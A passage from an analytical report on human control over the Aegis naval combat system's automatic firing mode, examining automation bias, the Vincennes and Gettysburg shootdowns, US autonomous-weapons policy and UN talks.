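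Auto-Special exists for attacks that overwhelm the watch, and in such an attack the crew could only partly follow the practice Scharre saw. The TAO could keep the key at red until the raid appeared, but that might cause a delay of a second or two, which could matter. In Montgomery's fictional attack on USS Nitze, the key is off when the alarm sounds, less than five seconds before impact, and the ship's missiles have barely begun to climb when the attack hits.

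Turning the key back to red after each shot would weaken the ship's defense much more. In the time budget's example of four fast missiles, the ship had 23.5 seconds to launch and needed 5 seconds per engagement. If the TAO turned the key to red for ten seconds to check one doubtful track, the ship would have time to stop two missiles instead of four. The computer might recover some of this time by preparing shots during the pause. As Scharre describes it, the switch disables all the ship's weapons, so the TAO cannot use it to spare a fighter while the ship keeps shooting at missiles. In a real raid, the key would almost certainly stay at green until the shooting was over.

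The crew's remaining option is to halt or abort individual engagements. If the computer starts a new engagement every five seconds and a supervisor needs ten seconds to check a track, the supervisor can check only half the engagements. The rest of the watch can share the work, but they have other jobs during a raid.

The crew may not see every track. CSET lists a "drop-track" doctrine for Aegis, which automatically removes tracks from an operator's display if they meet set criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter. This makes a crowded screen easier to read, but if the criteria are wrong, the supervisor may never see a track that needed checking.

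In a saturation attack, the crew can choose when automatic fire starts and ends but can review only some of the shots in between.

### Control in advance and control in the moment

Galluch told Scharre that the goal is always to ensure "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". Under Auto-Special, people make that decision in advance, when they write the rule, activate it and turn the key. With a veto, a person may stop the engagement after the computer has picked a target. The table shows what would remain of each form of control if a ship had ten seconds' warning.

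| Form of control | When people exercise it | What remains with ten seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the rules | Weeks or months earlier | All of it |
| Activating the rules | Beforehand, or at the first warning | Little, unless the captain has already done it |
| Turning the key to green | When an attack appears | One turn, which covers every track |
| Halting an engagement | In the seconds before launch | Almost nothing |
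| Destroying the missile | During its flight | A few seconds at most |

Limits set in advance, such as a speed limit or an excluded sector, still work when only seconds remain, but they cover only what the captain foresaw. The veto is supposed to catch everything else, such as a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, but the crew has largely lost the chance to use it by the time the ship is under the kind of attack that justifies Auto-Special. A captain who activates Auto-Special should therefore assume that the computer will apply the rules as written, including any mistakes in them.

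*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military has fielded a system, so reviewers should examine the design before the government awards a contract. This is true of some parts of Aegis, such as the displays and the abort function, which a captain cannot redesign at sea. It is less true of the firing rules, which each crew rewrites for each deployment.

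### Why a supervisor may not use the veto

A person who has enough time to intervene may still fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice from the machine, as when an operator in Auto SM fires at a friendly aircraft because the computer has flagged it as a threat. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The supervisor of an Auto-Special engagement mainly risks errors of omission, because the computer can fire without human action.

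Reliable automation can make this worse. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more such errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew might therefore pay the least attention to a well-tested doctrine statement that had been right for weeks.

Supervisors can also lose track of the situation and then have to take over at the worst moment. CSET gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the pilots faced so many alerts that they failed to recognize a stall. Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system, called the region between manual control and reliable full automation the "dangerous middle ground".

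### Bode and Watts's study

Bode and Watts (2021) give the fullest version of this objection for air defense in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least 60 countries have operated: 11 for short-range defense, 11 for area defense and 6 for use against ballistic missiles. For each system, they looked at which tasks the machine performs and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could, they also recorded its response time in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. They then examined four sets of accidents, including the Vincennes shootdown.

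Bode and Watts's main finding is that operators have gradually moved from active control to passive supervision, until in some situations their control has become "effectively meaningless". Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, and Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time. They also argue that governments have come to treat this reduced role as normal without ever openly debating it.

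They classify Aegis as a ballistic missile defense system and note that crews can run it in automatic mode in certain circumstances. The six-second figure is not for Aegis, although the demonstration at Dahlgren suggests that Auto-Special is about as fast.

Bode and Watts also argue that approving a shot can become no more than a "time-restricted veto" when the system works at machine speed. They are right that an operator with three seconds to approve a shot has no better chance to assess it than one with three seconds to stop it. But if the operator does nothing in that time, a system that fires unless vetoed will shoot, while one that needs approval will not. This could determine whether the ship shoots down an airliner that the crew has mistaken for an attacker.

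Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue has limits. It relies on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they describe its entries as indicative rather than definite. A short response time shows what the equipment can do, not how crews use it, and a ship with its key at red cannot fire at all. They also chose some systems, including Aegis, because of well-known disasters. Their study is good evidence that supervision can fail and that it leaves crews little time to think, but the study can't show how often supervision fails.

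### The reply from Aegis practice

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control: operators must understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices. Aegis crews arguably meet the first condition, since they write and test the rules themselves. CSET describes the Navy's approach as "a bias towards the human", and contrasts it with Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each air track, and the Navy trains them to expect equipment to fail.

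The operators Montgomery interviewed distrusted Aegis partly because they did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact, and partly because the radar can show objects that do not exist and miss ones that do. Such distrust makes people less likely to defer to the computer, but it does not help them tell a good engagement from a bad one.

Doubting the equipment does not always make a crew more cautious. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual which warns that faulty equipment may cause a failed IFF check and advises sending aircraft to look. But if time is short, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

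A veto is also more useful if the supervisor has information that the computer lacks. Bode and Watts cite an upgrade to Crotale, a French short-range system, that added an infrared camera. The manufacturer says operators can use the camera to tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they could not do by radar. An Aegis supervisor who looks only at the track file checks the computer's decision against the same data that produced it. A radio call to the carrier or a report from a nearby pilot would be a better check, but either takes time.

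Montgomery agrees with Bode and Watts that a person with a few seconds to act is a poor safeguard, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Bode and Watts want international law to require meaningful human control. Montgomery is more worried that waiting for a person could lose the ship, and thinks the Navy should make its automation predictable and transparent enough for crews to trust it.

### Are military operators less prone to automation bias?

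Newer research suggests they might be. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from an earlier nine-country experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which might be wrong, and they could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated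 rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when the source was still in testing (4.6 percent). This habit would be useful in a crew deciding how far to trust a new doctrine statement.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets' results cover 516 trials. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the design would produce about 524 trials with an AI. The 516 therefore seem to include trials where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already chosen the right answer before they received it.

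The cadets were not Aegis operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also judged each aircraft before receiving advice, whereas an Auto-Special supervisor may not look closely at a track until the computer has begun to engage it. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it could not test whether someone watching a computer that is about to fire, with no alarm sounding, would step in to stop it.

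## What do the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns show?

In both known cases of an Aegis ship mistakenly shooting down an aircraft, the captain decided to fire. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 on 22 December 2024. The two crews made different errors. More automation would probably have prevented some of them, but it would have repeated others faster.

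### Iran Air 655

The Navy's inquiry is the best source on the Vincennes shootdown. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's radar, Command and Decision (C&D) system and Weapons Control System. Investigators could not recover the console actions of the captain or his two senior advisers, so the tapes show what information was available to these officers but not which of it they looked at.

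Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The flight was 27 minutes late but otherwise normal. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and missiles hit it about seven minutes later.

| | Aegis data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Civilian code 6760 throughout | Military code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
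| Altitude | Climbing, and at 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots, in the ship's report afterwards |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Off the center of the airway and apparently moving to attack |

The F-14 error probably began with a separate IFF display. A sailor selected the airliner on it as the plane left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which the display accepted replies didn't move with the aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds he was probably querying the airport. Radio waves were traveling unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. C&D automatically queried tracks once a minute, on military and civilian modes, and never recorded a military code for the airliner. But the sailor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large shared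 screen.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor coordinating the air tracks kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, while his own console showed it climbing. The Navy's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that belief. Fogarty also suggests more simply that the sailor may have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The captain could not check the altitude on the shared screens because they could not display it. His main adviser on air threats could have checked it on his own console, but said he "had no reason to doubt" the reports. Sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell toward the sea.

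One officer did stand up and say that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had also asked his superior for permission to fire, and the superior agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. But the superior had no live data link, so he couldn't check the identification himself. The ship sent five of its nine warnings on a military frequency and the other four on the civilian distress frequency, which the airline pilot probably wasn't monitoring.

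The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two sailors aboard took it for a commercial flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat to his ship based on its path, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. His decision was easier because Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading toward the ship. Still, his reasoning shows that an F-14 was not necessarily an attacker. F-14s had patrolled from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and the report mentions no attack by any of them.

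The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last one may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and silent. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on C&D.

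### Who fired

The record of button presses contradicts accounts that blame an autonomous mode. In the two minutes before launch, the sailor supervising the missiles pressed a button more than 20 times to request an illuminator radar. The presses had no effect because the officer responsible for air defense had not completed the authorization. That officer, who was inexperienced in the role, pressed "engage" four times without choosing a weapon, and the system repeatedly prompted him to select one.

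Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Three seconds later, the officer pressed the correct button for a Standard missile. The supervisor then obtained an illuminator, asked for confirmation and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left at 06:54:22 and the second at 06:54:23. In Auto-Special, nobody would have had to press these buttons once Rogers had turned the key.

Singer's claim that the crew had "only veto power" is therefore wrong. If the crew could only veto a launch, the missiles would have launched while the officer was still pressing the wrong buttons. The sequence best fits manual control or Semi-Auto, because the officer had to choose the weapon himself. The computer did much of the rest, including tracking the aircraft and, eight seconds after impact, assessing that the ship had probably destroyed it.

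The exact setting is uncertain because the Navy blacked out the first entry in the report's list of active doctrine. The other entries are a rare public record of real Aegis doctrine statements. One labeled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet, and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Two others alerted operators to inbound aircraft, one at 45 to 55 miles and the other at 15 to 30 miles. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode against air targets, but "hold fire" was on.

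The report also states that no target set off an alert during the engagement, even though the airliner flew toward the ship from 30 miles away to 15. The published summary of the alert rule may leave out a condition, or the computer may have defined "inbound" more narrowly than a reader would. Either way, an officer who relied on the summary would have expected an alert.

### Would good doctrine have spared the airliner?

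Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired on Iran Air 655 under well-written doctrine. Applying possible rules to the recorded track is one way to test this. At 15 nautical miles from the ship, the airliner was flying between 11,000 and 12,000 feet at about 375 knots and replying with a civilian code. Its recorded bearings and course suggest that it would have passed three or four nautical miles from the ship, if the ship's own movement is ignored.

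All the rules below are invented. Each applies to aircraft that the crew has labeled as unknown or enemy.

| Rule | Result for the airliner | Attackers it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimmer rule: below 500 feet, faster than 450 knots, passing within 2 nautical miles | Spared | Fighters at medium altitude |
| Fighter rule: inbound, within 15 nautical miles, faster than 350 knots | Fired on | Slower aircraft |
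| Fighter rule, exempting civilian IFF codes | Spared | Fighters using a civilian code |
| Fighter rule, with a 10,000-foot ceiling | Spared | Fighters above 10,000 feet |
| Fighter rule, limited to tracks that the crew has labeled F-14 | Fired on | Fighters without that label |

Under the basic fighter rule, the computer would have fired when the airliner was 15 miles away, five miles farther out than when Rogers fired. The 10,000-foot ceiling would have spared the airliner, but only narrowly, because the computer would have fired if the ceiling had been 12,000 feet.

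The identity condition would not have protected the airliner. A standing order required US ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had this label before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crist later ordered a correction to that guidance. The steady climb was better evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but the public list of conditions for Aegis statements includes altitude and not rate of climb, so a captain may have been unable to write a rule against firing at a climbing aircraft.

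The best support for Scharre's argument comes from testing. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the airspace of one control center in Oman in one week that July. If a crew had tested the fighter rule on this traffic with the ship's weapons disabled, they would soon have seen the computer select airliners, and would presumably have changed the rule.

An attacker can exploit any exemption that protects airliners. According to Fogarty, Iranian military aircraft had used both civilian and military IFF codes and sometimes followed commercial routes. Those routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. An Iranian aircraft could launch a Maverick missile from up to 13 miles away, so it did not need to dive or pass directly over the ship to attack.

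Scharre is therefore very probably right about doctrine written against sea-skimming missiles, which would have ignored the airliner. His claim is less well supported for doctrine written to stop the F-14 the crew thought they saw. A captain who wanted to stop such fighters without endangering airliners would probably have left those decisions to people, as Rogers did. Scharre also assumes some of what he needs to prove when he specifies "well-written" doctrine. The same crew would have had to write the rule, and they had warnings of an attack around the July 4 weekend and expected airliners to fly along the center of their airways.

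### The Gettysburg shootdown

The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. But the cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had taken no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen, launched hours before the shootdown.

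The ship's two main ways of recognizing friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several faults in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. It showed old replies, failed to display replies in the encrypted military Mode 5, and failed to match replies with tracks from a network that shares radar data between ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link that should have carried the jets' positions and identities, also kept dropping out. On the evening of the strike, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

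The people on watch did not know how poor their information was. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Gettysburg had also reduced her radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before firing, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems.

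A change of plan added to the confusion. The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to shoot down drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges of Gettysburg was surprised and called his superiors to raise his concern. Later, observers aboard his ship believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still in the air, both labeled "unknown".

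Shortly before 2 a.m., one of them was approaching the carrier after refueling other aircraft. The crew of Gettysburg mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired. The jet's two aviators saw the ship's missile turn toward them, ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or ignored.

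Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The Navy replaced Hodges a little over a month after the shootdown. According to Janes, the Navy blamed too little training with the carrier group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up when they think someone is making a mistake. But Navy officials also told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

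The software problem helps explain the captain's error but doesn't fully excuse it. More than 30 surface warships took part in the fighting, some presumably with the same fault, but none is publicly known to have shot down another American jet there. This suggests that the crew's preparation mattered, though the evidence is weak because other ships may have had near misses that the Navy did not disclose.

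The public accounts do not mention an engagement mode or doctrine statement. The finding about a "decision to engage" strongly suggests that a person approved at least the first shot, but it is unclear whether the ship was in manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, or whether a doctrine statement prompted the crew to fire. A rule limited to fast missiles might have spared the first jet, since aircraft slow sharply before landing. Without the jet's recorded speed and distance, nobody outside the Navy can test this as they can for the airliner.

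### Errors that automation would reduce or repeat

| Type of error | Vincennes | Gettysburg | Likely effect of automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of correct data | The crew believed that a climbing airliner was descending | The public accounts give no clear example | Would reduce it |
| Wrong or missing data | The separate IFF display probably showed another aircraft's reply | IFF and Link 16 failed to show that the jets were friendly | Would repeat it faster |
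| Wrong rule | A standing order labeled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" | None is public | Would repeat it faster |

Automation would have removed the altitude error on Vincennes, because a computer that tests whether an aircraft is below 10,000 feet does not confuse altitude with range when people are shouting. Better displays could do the same without letting the computer fire. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the shared screen, and a way to make the IFF display follow a selected track. The design of the displays made both of the main mistakes easier to make, so press coverage at the time, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, drew too sharp a contrast between the sailors' mistakes and a system that had worked.

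On Gettysburg, the computer would have had the same bad information as the crew. Under a doctrine statement to engage any unknown track without a valid IFF reply, it could have fired on both jets within seconds. In 2003, Patriot batteries similarly mistook friendly jets for missiles. Software could help by warning the crew when IFF fails, but a rule that tests only for a missing reply would treat a silent aircraft and a broken receiver the same way.

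In 1988, the C&D system on Vincennes matched the IFF replies to the right aircraft, but a sailor did not. In 2024, automatic matching was part of the fault on Gettysburg, and the watch did not know whether the ship's identification systems were working. A captain deciding how much to automate therefore needs to know whether those systems are working that day.

Both cases are also evidence against human approval as a safeguard. The crew of Vincennes trusted one another over the computer, which is the reverse of automation bias. On Gettysburg, a minute passed between the two shots, which should have been long enough to stop the second, but nobody did.

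### Does Aegis have a strong safety record?

Two wrongful shootdowns in about four decades may seem few for a system aboard so many ships. But the error rate is

wrongful shootdowns ÷ opportunities for one

and nobody has published the number of opportunities. The answer changes enormously with what one counts. In the month before the airliner was shot down, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which two were to airliners. With Iran Air 655 included, US ships had challenged three airliners and destroyed one. If the opportunities are instead all the commercial flights in the area, at the weekly rate recorded that July, the figure is about one in 8,000.

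Even a perfect count of opportunities would leave the rate uncertain. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, observing two of them gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the long-run average over the same period, a 30-fold range. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because the danger is concentrated in a few periods of combat. Crowe called the Vincennes engagement one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle, so the uneventful years before it were poor evidence of how the system and its crews would perform in combat.

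Near misses would provide more evidence, but few become public. On 8 June 1988, the frigate USS Halyburton, which did not have Aegis, told a British Airways flight to turn away. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Fogarty mentions this only as background to the shootdown of the airliner. The public might never have heard about the second jet near Gettysburg if the first missile had missed.

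Early official accounts can also be wrong. The Pentagon first claimed that Iran Air 655 was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes showed it was climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the Navy might have recorded the shootdown as a reasonable response to an aircraft that behaved like an attacker.

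The record is least informative about Auto-Special. People fired on the airliner and almost certainly on the first jet, so neither case shows how often automatic fire selects the wrong target. There is no publicly known wrongful shootdown in Auto-Special, but there is also no publicly known use of the mode in combat.

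## How do US policy and international talks classify a ship in Auto-Special?

US policy classes a ship's combat system as an autonomous weapon if it can be switched to Auto-Special, even if the crew has always fired manually. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in 2012, almost 30 years after the first Aegis ship entered service.

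### Which category fits each mode

The categories depend on whether an operator or the weapon system selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

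In manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, a person decides whether to engage each track, so all three are semi-autonomous uses. The computer may find targets, rank them and time the shot without changing the category, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. An operator who fires at every prompt without checking it would still count as having selected the target.

Auto-Special is an autonomous use because the computer selects the targets, even though the captain approved the rule. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes general classes and types. A statement that covers any low, fast, unidentified track describes a class, so approving it does not count as selecting the targets. The demonstration at Dahlgren was a closer case because only one track was on the screen, but turning the key did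 not limit the computer to that track.

The category does not change when the crew returns to manual control, because the definition covers any system that "can" select and engage targets. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous systems from its special review only if they have no autonomous mode. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a set of notes on the directive, gives Aegis and the Army's Patriot as examples of systems with several modes. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version. By this reading, a destroyer with no active doctrine still carries an autonomous weapon system.

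This rule is sensible because if the category depended on the current setting, a developer could avoid review by presenting a weapon in its semi-automatic mode, and a crew could later switch it over in seconds. But the category gives little indication of how a ship actually fights.

"Operator-supervised" also describes a design, and the definition sets no minimum time for a person to react. Aegis has a firing key and an abort button, so it appears to qualify. But if the ship fired by mistake at a friendly jet approaching from three nautical miles away, its missile would arrive in about five seconds. If an abort took three seconds to work, the crew would have less than two seconds to press the button. Someone could argue that, at least at short range, such a system does not let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and the directive does not resolve this.

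### The senior review and its exemption

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it stays within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

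The Department of Defense exempts some supervised defenses from this review. For a ship, the exemption has five conditions:

- Operators supervise the system.
- It engages "materiel targets".
- Its purpose is "local defense".
- It intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It defends "platforms with onboard personnel".

A destroyer that uses Auto-Special against a salvo of missiles aimed at itself meets all five conditions. Aegis has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for purely semi-autonomous weapons, but it can use the one for supervised defense. Scharre's comment that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed" therefore does not necessarily mean that Aegis needs senior approval.

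The exemption probably does not cover using Auto-Special against a single slow drone, even to defend the ship itself. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, so its attack is hard to call time-critical when the ship first detects it. The exemption could still apply if many drones attacked together.

It is wider in another respect, because "materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets. A fighter with two people in it therefore counts as materiel, and so would an airliner. This condition excludes a weapon that selects individual people, but not one that could destroy an aircraft with 290 people aboard. Airline passengers depend on other protections, such as the law of war and the department's requirement to minimize unintended engagements.

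An exempt system must still go through testing and legal review, and the department must document why it qualifies for the exemption. The displays must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. This would help a crew with several doctrine statements active, some of which let the system fire automatically while others require approval.

A Department of Defense directive requires appropriate testing of changes made to a system after its initial operational test, but it does not mention rules that a crew writes at sea. A new doctrine statement can change what the ship fires at as much as a software update can. If it counts as a change to the system, a crew that edits a statement hours before an attack may not have time to meet the testing requirement. If it doesn't, the requirement does not cover some of the changes most likely to cause a wrongful shootdown.

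### Can the exemption cover another ship?

Destroyers often defend other ships. The exemption covers "onboard and/or networked defense", so the weapon does not have to be aboard the ship it protects. The meaning of "local" is unclear because the directive does not define it. The table gives the most likely reading for a destroyer under a time-critical or saturation attack.

| What the destroyer defends | Does an exemption fit? | Reason |
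|---|---|---|
| Itself | Yes | This is the central case |
| A carrier 20 km away | Very likely | The carrier has a crew and shares tracks with the destroyer |
| A merchant ship close by | Probably | It has a crew, and the defense is local in the ordinary sense |
| A merchant ship 20 km away | Uncertain | It has a crew, but may share no data with the destroyer, and 20 km may not be "local" |
| An uncrewed naval vessel | Yes | A separate exemption covers it |

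A flow chart in the same directive supports a broad reading. One of its questions is whether a supervised system defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks. The question omits the word "local", so it also covers the distant merchant ship. But the department offers the chart as an aid, so the fuller text probably takes priority.

In some of these cases, a destroyer using only its own radar could not intercept the missile in time anyway. If a missile skimmed the sea toward the distant merchant ship from the side away from the destroyer, then under the earlier time-budget assumptions, the destroyer's radar would first see it 25 km away, when it was 5 km from the merchant ship and 17 seconds from impact. An interceptor averaging 900 meters per second would need at least 22 seconds to reach the merchant ship. The destroyer could help only with an earlier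 track from an aircraft or another ship, which would make the defense networked. The destroyer can see high-flying drones and ballistic missiles from much farther away, so the meaning of "local" matters more for them.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels is looser. Scharre notes that it omits "local defense" and the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks. It also allows the military to put a supervised system such as Aegis aboard an uncrewed vessel without special approval, which the 2012 version did not. Under a literal reading, a destroyer has more freedom to fire automatically in defense of an uncrewed boat than of a merchant ship with 20 sailors aboard. The drafters may have wanted to make it easier to protect drones, but it is hard to see why protecting people should carry more conditions.

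A captain cannot settle these questions alone. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use a system. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region, must make sure that nobody uses the system in other ways without approval. No ruling on the distant merchant ship appears to be public.

### The overdue revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and gave the department 90 days, until 3 September. The department appears not to have publicly announced a revised directive by late November. It may have issued one without announcing it, since in April it changed its guidance on choosing targets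 without disclosing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Until a new version is public, the 2023 text is the best guide to US policy.

The memorandum does not mention supervised defenses. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as being able to watch what a system does and correct it when necessary. That describes a person on the loop, and Auto-Special would meet the definition in theory. Judging only from the president's instructions, the revision seems more likely to keep or widen the exemption for ship defenses than to narrow it.

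Other recent decisions point the same way. The targeting guidance describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and, if wars become fast enough, "completely autonomous systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons, with legal reviews due within 10 days. But the memo does not change the rules for using those weapons.

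A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Under the department's definitions, Auto-Special autonomously selects and strikes targets. The official may not have considered hand-written rules to be AI, or may have counted activating them as the critical decision.

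People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and the definitions may change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need only an update. For Aegis, the current definitions already give a fairly clear answer. Congress may also set rules, since a Senate panel has approved some (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

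### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

In early September 2026, 128 states agreed on a non-binding text, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing a Washington Post story, reports that the two countries first had several safeguards removed. The draft had required a person to verify any AI-identified target before a strike, systems to work "predictably" and "reliably", and users to take ethics into account. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* cites three people familiar with the closed session, who said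 the two delegations made their changes over about 15 hours on the last day, too quickly for smaller delegations to respond.

The verification rule would have been the hardest for Auto-Special to meet, because the mode is meant to fire without anyone checking each target. But the rule may not have applied, since Aegis doctrine statements may not count as AI and shooting down an incoming missile may not count as a strike. Predictability would have been easier to show, since a crew can read its own rules. Reliability would have been harder to show, because the Pentagon's testers had found one recent version of Aegis unsuitable for operations, partly because it was unreliable.

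The treaty's members met again from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but they did not succeed. States agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

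Around 100 countries supported the move towards an agreement, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Public accounts of the meetings do not give any state's position on ship defenses. The three opponents would in effect leave ship defenses outside any ban, because they do not want a binding one.

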